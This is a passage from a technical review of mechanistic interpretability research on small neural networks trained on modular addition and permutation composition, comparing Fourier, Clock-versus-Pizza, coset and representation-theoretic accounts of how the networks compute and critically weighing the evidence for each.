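Swaroop used the same procedure on networks that had failed to generalise, including some trained on tables in which up to 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. With 30 per cent wrong, the networks got 0.40 per cent of unseen pairs right before rebuilding and 95.8 per cent after. Swaroop concludes that the correct algorithm was already in the weights and that grokking sharpens it.

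This conclusion needs checking, because the procedure imposes the form of a working solution. It gives every neuron clean single-frequency waves, makes all the waves the same height, and removes the biases (constants that neurons add to their inputs). The table shows the accuracy of each set of weights. All the rebuilt networks use square input waves and cosine output waves.

| Weights | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
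|---|---|
| Trained with 30% wrong answers, unchanged | 0.40% |
| The same network, rebuilt | 95.8% |
| Trained on correct answers, at the point of memorisation | 0.0% |
| The same network, rebuilt | 85.2% |
| The same network, rebuilt with its learned heights and biases | 55.2% |
| Random weights, rebuilt | about 1% |
| Ideal waves that follow the phase rule, without training | 98.5% |

The random-weight control has an accuracy of about 1 in 97, the same as guessing, so imposing waves on arbitrary weights does not produce addition. But the last row shows that a network needs no training if its phases follow the rule. Swaroop found that the choice of frequencies made no difference as long as they were evenly distributed. The rebuilt networks therefore took mainly the relation between the phases from training, and the procedure supplied the rest.

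The high accuracies also make the original weights look more orderly than they were, because summing many neurons amplifies partial agreement. In the three ReLU networks that Swaroop examined more closely at the point of memorisation, no neuron counted as structured, and the average periodicity score was 2.6, within the random range. The strongest frequency matched across all three lists in 16 per cent of neurons, which is far more than the 0.04 per cent expected by chance but still a weak pattern compared with the finished network.

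An observer can therefore decode the beginnings of a solution before the network generalises, but there is no evidence that the network uses them at that point. Its accuracy on unseen pairs was zero, and rebuilding helped much less when the learned heights and biases were kept. Nanda and colleagues likewise found that their transformer did not depend on its main frequencies while it was memorising.

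He and colleagues' equations predict that phases align while the weights are still small, so it is not surprising that a trace of the phase rule appears early in training. Gromov's measure of periodicity rises from the start of training, although Gromov writes that periodic structure does not form while the network is memorising.

The procedure can also miss a solution that a network has learned. After training, networks with the activation function tanh, an S-shaped curve, got 99.6 per cent of unseen pairs right, but after rebuilding they got 0.8 per cent. In many of their neurons, the output phase was half a turn from the value given by Gromov's rule, so the imposed form was wrong for these networks.

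### Where the waves come from

All these analyses split the weights into waves. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, object that He and colleagues' theory of training presupposes that the Fourier basis is relevant to modular addition. The theory therefore explains which wave comes to dominate, but not why training should produce waves. The objection doesn't cast doubt on the finding that each neuron settles on one frequency, because random weights show no such concentration.

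Wang and colleagues derive the Fourier waves from the training examples instead of assuming them. For each first number a, they tabulate how often each second number b occurs with each answer c, and they call these tables probability signatures. If the examples cover every pair and have correct answers, c is always a + b, so the table for a describes a shift by a places around the circle. Fourier waves are the only complete set of patterns that change only in phase under every shift. When the weights are small, the tables determine the main terms in the training equations, and each frequency then develops separately.

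This theory resembles the earlier argument that modular addition is a convolution, but it explains more about training and makes predictions for other tasks. One such task is XOR, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and writes 1 wherever they differ. For XOR on the numbers 0 to 63, the theory predicts patterns of +1 and −1 known as the Hadamard basis. Wang and colleagues trained a network on this task and found that a growing number of neurons each concentrated on one of these patterns.

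They also tested whether their simplified equations could predict each neuron's frequency. In a 50-neuron network that added modulo 7, about half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted it correctly for 93 per cent of those. There are only three frequencies modulo 7, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. The test is small, and the equations describe only the early part of training.

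According to this theory, a network learns addition through the curvature of its activation function at zero. Tanh has no curvature there, and Wang and colleagues' tanh networks generalised poorly. Swaroop's tanh networks succeeded, possibly because they had biases, which can move a neuron to a curved part of tanh. Tanh bends in opposite directions on either side of zero, which would also explain why some output phases were off by half a turn.

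Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, uses a method that doesn't require choosing a basis first. The empirical neural tangent kernel measures how similarly small changes to the weights would affect the network's output f on two inputs:

$$K(x_1,x_2)=\sum_\mu \frac{\partial f(x_1)}{\partial W_\mu}\,\frac{\partial f(x_2)}{\partial W_\mu}$$

The sum runs over all the weights W. Calculating K for every pair of inputs gives a large table, and its leading eigenvectors are the patterns across inputs that account for most of the similarity. Lin applied this to a squaring network that adds modulo 29. The leading patterns formed two blocks of 56, each followed by a sharp drop in strength. The first block matched the sine and cosine waves in a and in b, and the second matched those in a + b and a − b. On a scale where 28 is a perfect match, the first block scored 27.5 for waves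 in a and the second scored 26.5 for waves in a + b, while random patterns scored about 1.8.

These scores are weaker evidence for waves than they seem, because the waves at all 14 frequencies can together form any function of a whose average is zero. A block of spikes or steps would match them equally well. The method did identify the relevant variables. However, the first block matched even before training because of how the kernel is built. The match with a + b is more informative, since it started low and rose fastest around the time the network began to generalise.

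Lin obtained better evidence for waves from a transformer that also adds modulo 29 but uses only frequencies 1 and 12. The five leading patterns in its attention and feedforward weights scored about 3.9 out of 4 for waves at those two frequencies, compared with about 0.15 for random patterns. Most functions of a and b could not match so few waves. Lin did not have to choose a basis to find these patterns with the kernel, but still had to compare them with a list of waves to identify them.

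## Whether learned attention changes the method of addition

Two-layer networks add without attention, but Nanda and colleagues attributed part of the multiplication in their transformer to some of its attention heads. Learned attention may therefore give a network a second way to add. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues argued that it does and named the two methods. In 2025, another group examined the same trained networks and concluded that both kinds add in the same way.

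### Clock and Pizza

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Model A had constant attention, so every head gave the two numbers the same fixed weights. Its heads could only add the two embeddings, so it worked much like a two-layer network. Model B had ordinary learned attention. Both models placed the input numbers on circles, with each number a at the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/59.

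Clock is the method Nanda and colleagues described: the network adds the two angles. In Pizza, the network averages the two points on the circle and then doubles the angle of their midpoint. At each frequency, the two methods give an answer c these scores:

$$\text{Clock: }\cos w_k(a+b-c)\qquad\qquad \text{Pizza: }\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor in Pizza is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle.

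A clock face shows how Pizza works. Modulo 12 and at frequency 1, each number is 30 degrees from the next, so 8 lies at 240 degrees and 6 at 180. Their midpoint lies at 210 degrees, 0.87 of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling 210 gives 420 degrees, which is equivalent to 60 degrees, the position of 2. This matches 8 + 6 = 14, which is 2 modulo 12. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is on the opposite side of the circle, at 30 degrees, but doubling that angle also gives 60. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. Each answer's region is therefore a pair of opposite slices, which gives the method its name.

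A network can double the angle using only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs. If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, then |x| − |y| is roughly its distance from the centre times the cosine of the doubled angle. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the sine. For 8 + 6, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43) and the results are 0.32 and 0.61. A point with those two results as its coordinates lies at 63 degrees, close to the correct 60. Clock requires the network to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b. Learned attention can help because it multiplies values by weights that depend on the inputs.

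Pizza fails for 1 + 7. These numbers lie at 30 and 210 degrees, opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The same is true for 2 + 8 and 3 + 9, although the three sums have different answers. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are close, so their midpoint is near the centre and gives a very weak signal. A network that uses Pizza therefore needs more frequencies, at which those pairs are no longer nearly opposite.

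Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, trained 400 constant-attention networks to add modulo 17, using two-dimensional embeddings that can be plotted directly. Only 31 networks formed a circle, and these got 60 to 77 per cent of unseen pairs right on average, depending on the weight decay. That is roughly the accuracy one would expect from a method that needs several circles but has only one. Most of the other networks arranged the numbers in grids, often imperfect ones, and did worse on average.

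### The evidence for two methods

Zhong and colleagues devised two measures to tell the methods apart. One, gradient symmetricity, compares how an answer's score responds to small changes to a's embedding and to b's. In Pizza, the network adds the embeddings first, so the same change to either has the same effect. In Clock, the effect of changing a's embedding depends on b and vice versa, so the same change to each usually has different effects.

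Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's score depends on a − b. It is the average spread of that score among input pairs with the same difference, divided by its spread over all pairs. In Pizza, the difference largely determines the score, so distance irrelevance is low.

| Measure | Constant attention (Model A) | Learned attention (Model B) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
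| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

The last row comes from circle isolation, in which Zhong and colleagues kept only the directions along which the embeddings vary most. With a single circle, Model A's accuracy was 32.8 per cent overall and zero for certain values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. When each of Model A's three main circles was isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the model's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent.

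The evidence that Model A uses Pizza is therefore strong, but the evidence that Model B uses Clock is weaker, since it rests mostly on the absence of Pizza's characteristic patterns. Low gradient symmetricity shows that the two inputs affect the score differently, which could happen just because the attention weights depend on the inputs. Model B's scores for the correct answer also varied with a + b after circle isolation, which the Clock formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues suspected that isolating the circles had made the last step of the method imprecise.

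Learned attention made Clock-like results more likely but did not guarantee them. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that mixed constant and learned attention in different proportions. As the share of learned attention rose, the measures switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed a larger share before they switched. After several attempts, the researchers found a very wide network with fully learned attention that counted as Pizza on both measures (99.5 per cent and 0.156). In another network with learned attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded.

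These comparisons left out many networks. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and about 10 per cent or less of the deeper ones, had embeddings that formed clear circles. The others produced lines or looping curves, which Zhong and colleagues took as signs of further, unexplained methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) offers the simpler explanation that these shapes can come from the choice of which two embedding directions to plot. The plot shows a circle if both directions have the same frequency and a looping curve if their frequencies differ.

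### Inside the feedforward block

Zhong and colleagues inferred the doubling of the angle mostly from the feedforward block's inputs and outputs. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the block's neurons double the angle in constant-attention transformers that add modulo 59. Most neurons had one main frequency, and the phase of a neuron's output wave was almost exactly twice that of its input wave. Gromov derived the same rule for two-layer networks.

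Yip and colleagues treat the sum over neurons as an approximation to an integral. Suppose a frequency group contained infinitely many neurons, with phases φ spread evenly around the circle. Apart from the factor for the midpoint's length, their total contribution to the score of c would be:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(w_kc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\frac23\cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

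The left side contains the midpoint's angle, which is half the sum of the two input angles. The right side contains the full sum, so the neurons have doubled the angle.

Each neuron in a real group, which has a finite number of them, acts like one rectangle in an estimate of an integral, the area under a curve. The neuron's phase sets the rectangle's position, the size of its weights sets the width, and its activity times its output wave sets the height. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, neighbouring phases in the group for frequency 12 were about 3 degrees apart on average, though the gaps were uneven. The sum over neurons differed from the integral by 3 to 5 per cent, depending on the frequency.

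They also calculated a guaranteed limit on this error from the weights alone, without running the network on every pair of inputs. Someone who understands how a component works should be able to predict its behaviour with less computation than it takes to try every input. The limits were 48 to 70 per cent. This is low enough to show that the explanation is partly correct, but more than ten times the actual errors, so the explanation is far from complete.

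The pattern held in most of the 151 networks trained from different seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. Those 100 networks had 358 frequency groups in total, and the error was below 10 per cent in 82 per cent of the groups.

Yip and colleagues also found that the Clock formula fitted their main network's scores better than the Pizza formula did (R² of 0.98 against 0.86), even though the network had constant attention. ReLU's two components, x/2 and |x|/2, explain this result. The scores produced by the |x|/2 component alone fitted Pizza better (R² of 0.99 against 0.85 for Clock).

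The x half corrects Pizza's weakness. Most neurons also carry a smaller wave at twice their main frequency, which the x half passes on unchanged. Its contribution to the score is proportional to:

$$-\cos w_k(a-b)\,\cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

When a and b are opposite, the first cosine is −1, so this term favours the correct answer in exactly the cases where Pizza gives no signal. For 1 + 7 modulo 12, both numbers lie at 60 degrees on the circle of frequency 2, so their midpoint has its full length. The correct answer, 8, lies directly opposite, at 240 degrees on the original circle, and the minus sign reverses the signal so that it points to 8.

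The correction can remove most of the dependence on a − b. Without it, the factor in the Pizza formula ranges from 0 to 1. If the correction is 0.42 times as strong as the main term, the combined factor stays between 0.42 and 0.72. Zhong and colleagues had seen the same extra circles in Model A but found that they contributed little after training. They used a weight decay of 2, while Yip and colleagues used 0.01, and the higher weight decay may have removed most of the correction.

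This result weakens the case for Clock as a separate method. A network with constant attention can produce scores that nearly match the Clock formula, so a fit to that formula does not show that attention multiplied the waves.

### One wave for each input

McCracken and colleagues looked at what enters each neuron before ReLU. They trained transformers with Zhong and colleagues' constant and learned attention, as well as networks without attention, with one to four layers. In the first layer of all of them, the input to most neurons was well described by one wave in a plus one wave in b:

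$$N(a,b)=\cos(w_ka+\varphi_a)+\cos(w_kb+\varphi_b)$$

This formula contains no product of a wave in a and a wave in b, as it would if attention had already completed the multiplication that Clock requires. Nanda and colleagues did include such products in their formula for a neuron's activity, but ReLU creates products when it acts on a sum of two waves, so finding them after ReLU does not show that attention produced them.

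The fit is imperfect. In narrow networks, many neurons carry a second frequency, which fades as the networks become wider. In deeper transformers, some neurons after the first layer carry waves in a + b, as expected once an earlier layer has done some of the addition. McCracken and colleagues tested the description by replacing the neurons' inputs with the fitted waves. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent for a large share of the training settings, including in transformers with learned attention. In those networks, anything else that attention adds to the first-layer neurons is unnecessary for getting the right answer, although it may make the network more confident.

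McCracken and colleagues go further and describe all these networks as using one algorithm, based on an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The ordinary theorem applies when the modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, such as 91 = 7 × 13. If a sum leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10 modulo 91. The numbers that leave a given remainder form a coset, a set of evenly spaced numbers, and these two cosets share only the number 10 modulo 91.

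A wave can pick out a coset. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every 6 numbers, so a neuron with that frequency responds identically to 0, 6, 12 and so on. Modulo 67, which is prime, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every 6.09 numbers. The neuron's response now changes slightly at each step of 6, and after enough steps it disappears. McCracken and colleagues call a run of numbers separated by such steps an approximate coset. Each frequency favours the correct answer and others in the same approximate coset. Adding the scores from several frequencies leaves the correct answer as the only one that all of them favour. (Networks that compose permutations use exact cosets, as the next section explains.)

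The definition of an approximate coset is very broad because it allows a run of any length. Any neuron with a single frequency is therefore active on an approximate coset, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their proof. Finding approximate cosets in a network thus adds little to the finding that its neurons have single frequencies.

McCracken and colleagues' evidence that networks tend to learn exact cosets is also mixed. Networks that added modulo 66 learned frequencies that give exact cosets more often than they learned other frequencies. But among 100,000 networks without attention that added modulo 91, all frequencies were about equally common. McCracken and colleagues treat both results as support for their account, the first because networks seem to tend toward exact cosets and the second because approximate ones seem to work just as well. Neither result supports the account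 much, because it fits both outcomes.

Their prediction about the number of frequencies is more informative. If a network picks its frequencies at random, the chance that a wrong answer scores well overall shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each frequency added. There are n − 1 wrong answers to rule out, where n is the modulus, so the number of frequencies needed grows like the logarithm of n. McCracken and colleagues' formula for m, the number of frequencies, is:

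$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

With at least this many frequencies, the correct answer scores more than δm above every other answer with probability at least ρ. If δ is 0.156 and ρ is one half, the condition becomes m > ln n. For a modulus of n = 113, ln n is about 4.7, and Nanda and colleagues' transformer used five frequencies.

That match is partly luck, because other reasonable choices of δ and ρ give different numbers. The derivation is also not a strict proof, because it replaces each cosine with a parabola that overstates the gap between right and wrong answers, and because it assumes that all frequencies contribute equally. But the experiments support the general trend. In networks trained with moduli from below 10 to several thousand, the number of learned frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, with or without learned attention.

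Two-layer networks that receive one-hot vectors directly are an exception to this trend. They tend to learn every possible frequency, as He and colleagues' modulo-23 network did. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a learned embedding or another hidden layer reduced the number of frequencies to a handful, but they do not know why.

### The frequency group as a unit

The claim that the networks share a method became more specific when researchers examined whole frequency groups. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, record the inputs to every neuron in a group for each of the 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of numbers. Each pair becomes a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and the points form a shape.

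Plotting the output of attention for each pair of inputs can distinguish Clock from Pizza. In Clock, attention adds the angles, so all pairs with the same sum should land on the same point of a circle. In Pizza, attention only adds the embeddings, so the points should fill a disc, with opposite pairs, such as 1 and 7 on a clock face, near its centre.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this on Zhong and colleagues' saved models. The Pizza model's group for frequency 17 formed a disc, as expected, and the Clock model's group for frequency 21 formed almost the same disc. In both cases, two directions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance.

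They also prove a theorem that explains when a disc appears. It starts from McCracken and colleagues' formula for a neuron's input. If a neuron has the same phase φ for both numbers, the formula can be rewritten as:

$$(\cos w_ka+\cos w_kb)\cos\varphi-(\sin w_ka+\sin w_kb)\sin\varphi$$

The two expressions in brackets are twice the coordinates of the midpoint. They are the same for every neuron in the group, and only the weights cos φ and −sin φ differ. The table, with 3,481 rows and one column per neuron, is therefore built from two independent patterns. It has rank 2, and its points lie on a disc.

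If the phases for a and b vary independently, the neurons need four patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of a and b. The table then has rank 4, and the points form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A torus keeps the positions of a and b separate, so opposite pairs no longer map to one point.

The theorem's main assumptions are that each neuron's input is a sum of one wave in a and one in b, and that the phases vary enough across neurons for the patterns to be independent. Rank 4 also requires at least four neurons. The two cases do not cover every possibility, because a group in which the two phases always differ by the same amount also has rank 2.

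The first assumption already excludes Clock, because no function of a plus a function of b can equal cos wₖ(a + b). Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues acknowledge that Clock cannot occur under their assumptions, so the theorem alone is no evidence against attention adding the angles. That evidence comes from measurements showing that neurons in trained networks satisfy the assumptions.

To take these measurements on a larger scale, they trained 703 networks of each of four designs. Two of the designs were transformers, one with constant attention and one with learned attention. The other two had no attention. One of these added the embeddings, and the other placed them side by side so that each number had its own weights. For every neuron, they found the pair of inputs that activated it most. If the neuron's two phases are equal, this pair should have a = b.

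Neurons clustered around such pairs in both kinds of transformer and in the network that added the embeddings, but were spread widely in the side-by-side network. The statistical distance between the two transformers' results was 0.034, while their distances from the side-by-side network's results were 0.17 and 0.20. By this measure, having separate weights for a and b makes far more difference than learning attention.

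This also fits the two-layer networks in the previous section. The network studied by He and colleagues uses the same weights for both inputs, and each neuron's score contains the square of Pizza's factor, so its signal is also weak for opposite pairs. Gromov's networks use separate weights with independent phases, which would give a torus. Zhong and colleagues had noticed that placing the embeddings side by side gave very different results from adding them.

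The disc describes only the first step. In networks with two or three hidden layers, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues counted the holes in the shapes and found that the disc usually became a circle in later layers. In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues write that both kinds of transformer contain Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and, in later layers and the scores, Clock-like waves in a + b. On this view, Clock and Pizza describe different stages of one computation.

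### What the older measures still detect

Zhong and colleagues' measures clearly separated the two kinds of transformer, which is puzzling if both work in the same way. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetricity for all 205,379 combinations of two inputs and an answer, whereas Zhong and colleagues had sampled 100. The results for the two kinds of transformer overlapped, and neither measure always separated them. Results for networks with learned attention varied widely, depending on which frequencies the networks had learned and how far their neurons' two phases differed.

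The measures nevertheless show a real difference on average. The statistical distance between the two kinds of transformer was 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.78 for gradient symmetricity. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call these distances small, but they label the second a "very strong difference" in their own table. That was the smallest gradient-symmetricity distance between any two of the four designs, but the others ranged only from 0.97 to 1.35.

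Part of the difference probably comes from attention. In transformers with learned attention, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found some first-layer neurons whose input also contained a wave in a + b. They conclude that attention acts as a weak nonlinearity, which does a little of the multiplication while the neurons do most of it. This is compatible with Nanda and colleagues' finding that two of their four heads output products of waves. Those heads may well multiply, but the later results make it unlikely that such networks do most of the multiplication in attention.

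How much a particular network relies on the products that attention creates is still uncertain. Even when a disc accounts for 99 per cent of the variance, the remaining 1 per cent can have a large effect on the scores. McCracken and colleagues' replacement test is better evidence because it changes the network, but it measures only accuracy. A direct test would remove only these products and measure the loss, especially for pairs of nearly opposite numbers, where the Pizza algorithm is weakest.

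### When two networks use the same algorithm

Some of the disagreement concerns the word "algorithm". Zhong and colleagues use it for the way a network combines two numbers at one frequency. McCracken and colleagues use it for the whole network's strategy. They compare this to a standard graph search method, which stays the same whether a programmer stores the data in a list or a queue. By their definition, Clock and Pizza are the same algorithm even if attention does all the multiplication in one and none in the other, because both identify the answer by adding scores from several frequencies.

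That definition is reasonable, but it makes agreement between networks easier to find. Almost any network that adds with several waves would meet it, so it specifies little about what a particular attention head or neuron does. The claim that both transformers form the same disc is narrower and easier to disprove, so evidence for it is more valuable.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also include the side-by-side network in their common account, because adding the coordinates of a to those of b projects a torus onto a disc. But the projection loses information. The pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) are different points on the torus, while both lie at the centre of the disc. Only a network with a disc needs some way to correct for this, so someone trying to predict the two networks' errors would have good reason to treat them as different.

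Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, argue that any comparison of networks' methods must specify a level of detail, because definitions of equivalence without one lead to absurd results. They propose that two descriptions of networks are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To test this without knowing the descriptions, they make variants of each network by changing parts that do not affect its behaviour. They then check whether the internal activations of one network's variants are as similar to the other network's activations as to its own.

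They calibrated the test on networks built to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the built-in methods sorted the list and two counted its entries. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods but 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. The test can therefore detect when two methods are related but not identical, and this may be the best description of how Clock and Pizza compare. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, still cites Clock and Pizza as evidence that networks can solve the same task with different algorithms, but also cites the later work that unifies them.

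## Permutations and modular multiplication

Zhong and colleagues proposed that two kinds of transformer use different methods, Clock and Pizza. In work on permutations, two research groups trained networks of the same design on the same task but disagreed about what the neurons do. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the networks multiply matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* that the networks test whether the answer belongs to certain sets of permutations.

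### Groups, representations and cosets

A permutation is a reordering of a fixed number of objects. Five cards in a row, for example, have 120 permutations. Carrying out one permutation and then another has the same effect as some single permutation, and every permutation has one that undoes it. Mathematicians call a set with such an operation a group. The whole numbers from 0 to 112 also form a group under addition modulo 113. The order of the inputs doesn't affect the sum, but it usually affects the result of combining two permutations.

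The networks receive two permutations, a and b, as one-hot vectors and must predict ab, the permutation equivalent to applying b and then a. Five cards have 120 permutations, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs.

A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that the matrices multiply in the same way as the members combine. With three cards, for example, swapping the first two and then the last two moves the first card to the end and the others forward one place. In matrices (the right-hand one acts first):

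$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&1&0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\1&0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

All such matrices leave a column of three equal numbers unchanged. Removing that fixed direction leaves 2 × 2 matrices that cannot be split further, so the representation they form is called irreducible. The same step for five cards gives 4 × 4 matrices, which form the standard representation. The sign representation assigns 1 to a permutation made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. For modular addition, the irreducible representations are essentially rotations, one for each frequency, so the waves in earlier sections are a special case.

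Cosets divide a group into equal parts. Two of the six permutations of three cards leave the third card in place, and these two form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one. Two others move the third card to position 1, and the last two move it to position 2. Each of the three pairs is a coset of the subgroup. Sorting the permutations by which card ends up in position 3 also gives three cosets, of a slightly different kind.

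### The case for matrices

In Chughtai and colleagues' account, the embedding stores the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), the neurons multiply them to get ρ(ab), and the last layer scores each answer c:

$$\text{score}(c)=\text{tr}\big[\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big]$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. If c is the correct answer, the product in the brackets is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the trace is 2 cos wₖ(a + b − c), the same score as in Nanda and colleagues' method apart from a constant.

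The network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely has 128 neurons and uses only the standard and sign representations. These account for nearly all the variance of the embeddings and 94 per cent of the variance of the output weights. The traces for the two representations explain 84.8 per cent of the variance in the scores. Of the neurons, 119 belong to the standard representation, 7 to the sign representation, and 2 are never active.

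The evidence for the multiplication itself is less direct. Entries of ρ(a), ρ(b) and ρ(ab) together explain 88 per cent of the variance of the standard neurons, but ρ(ab) contributes only 11.3 per cent. Yet when Chughtai and colleagues removed the directions for the standard ρ(ab), the loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 of a uniform guess. Removing the directions for ρ(a) and ρ(b) did not change the loss. The network therefore depends on something that ρ(ab) describes, but Chughtai and colleagues do not explain how ReLU neurons would multiply two matrices.

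### The case for cosets

Stander and colleagues explain what individual neurons compute. Suppose a neuron tests whether ab moves the card in position 5 to position 1. Permutation b moves that card to some position p, and permutation a moves the card in some position q to position 1, so ab does this exactly when p = q. In their example, b contributes 2p − 6 to the neuron's input and a contributes 6 − 2q, so the total is 2(p − q), which is zero exactly when p = q.

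If p = 4 and q = 2, the input is 4. The neuron becomes active and lowers the scores of all answers that take card 5 to position 1, which rules out a coset. If p = 2 and q = 4, the input is −4 and ReLU outputs zero, as it does when the positions match, so an inactive neuron doesn't show whether they match. Another neuron with the signs reversed can detect the mismatches that this one misses. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of positions, are enough to identify any permutation of five cards.

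Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five cards and 100 on permutations of six. For each neuron, they searched all the subgroups for the one where the neuron's input varied least within cosets. Over 99.2 per cent of neurons showed some concentration on cosets, and for the vast majority the variation within cosets was below a millionth of the total. Some neurons concentrated on cosets of less obvious subgroups, such as one containing 20 permutations, rather than subgroups that fix a card.

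Removing the few neurons that did not concentrate on cosets left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-card networks. With a much stricter threshold, the median network lost 42 of its 128 neurons and still answered every pair correctly, although many other networks failed. Stander and colleagues also looked for matrix multiplication and found it only for the sign representation, where it amounts to multiplying 1 and −1.

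### Why both accounts fitted

The two accounts predict closely related scores. If a candidate answer c puts two of the five cards where ab puts them, then c and ab share two of the 25 cosets. The trace for the 5 × 5 permutation matrices is also 2, because the diagonal has a 1 for every card on which c and ab agree. The standard representation's trace is always one less. As Stander and colleagues point out, a network that counts shared cosets will therefore produce scores that look like traces.

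Chughtai and colleagues' ablation can't distinguish between the accounts either. Removing the directions for ρ(ab) also removes the information about cosets, because whether ab takes card 5 to position 1 is an entry of the permutation matrix for ab.

Stander and colleagues supported their account partly with interventions designed to test it. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated these interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only 0, so these networks cannot use exact cosets, which are stricter than the approximate cosets of the previous section. The table gives the average accuracy over 128 networks for each task.

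| Change to the network | Permutations of five cards | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the left input's embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

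Every change had the same kind of effect on both tasks. Stander and colleagues had thought it significant that taking the absolute value lowered the loss, because the matrix account does not predict this, but it also lowered the loss for addition. Passing these tests gives the coset account little support, although failing them would have counted heavily against it.

Other evidence does favour cosets. The output weights of neurons that test the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4 per cent, compared with −0.2 per cent for neurons that test cosets of different subgroups of the same type. The matrix account does not explain this difference. McCracken and colleagues overstate the coset results when they describe them as refuting Chughtai and colleagues' claim to a universal method, because the neurons also have the structure that Chughtai and colleagues reported.

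### A description that includes both

Wu and colleagues combined the two observations. The matrices of the standard representation move five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space among themselves, just as the permutations move five cards. With four cards, the points are the corners of a tetrahedron. Each neuron has a pair of these points, u and v, and all the neurons share one direction d. Up to scale, the neuron's activity and its output weight for answer c are:

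$$\text{ReLU}\big[u^{\top}\rho(a)\,d-d^{\top}\rho(b)\,v\big],\qquad -u^{\top}\rho(c)\,v$$

A point's height is its position along d. The first term in the ReLU is the height of the point that a moves to u, and the second is the height of the point that b moves v to. The heights cancel when ab moves v to u, so this is Stander and colleagues' test with heights instead of evenly spaced values. The output weight is lowest for the answers that move v to u and equal across all other answers.

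The shared direction makes the 25 tests reliable as a set. No active neuron counts against the correct answer. For any wrong answer c, the inputs to the five neurons whose v moves to u under c sum to zero, because each of the five heights is added once and subtracted once. If the heights all differ, the inputs cannot all be zero, so at least one is positive, and that neuron counts against c. The correct answer also wins by the same margin for every pair of inputs.

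Wu and colleagues prove that a single neuron's input weights have this form exactly when they satisfy both earlier descriptions. Each group had therefore reported a real property of the neurons, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine.

The new description also helps explain why networks trained from different seeds learn some representations more often than others. Over 50 runs, Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the standard representation far more often than another with matrices of the same size. Wu and colleagues explain that the other representation needs at least 10 points instead of 5, and so 100 neurons instead of 25. The representation that no network learned needs 20 points, or 400 neurons. The number of points is less useful for predicting how often networks learn the representations in between, since Chughtai and colleagues found three of them about equally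 often although they need 6, 10 and 12 points.

Nobody can yet predict which representations a given training run will learn, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers find out only after training. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) approaches the problem by restating He and colleagues' analysis of modular addition for all finite groups in which the order of combining elements does not matter. It then considers groups in which the order does matter.

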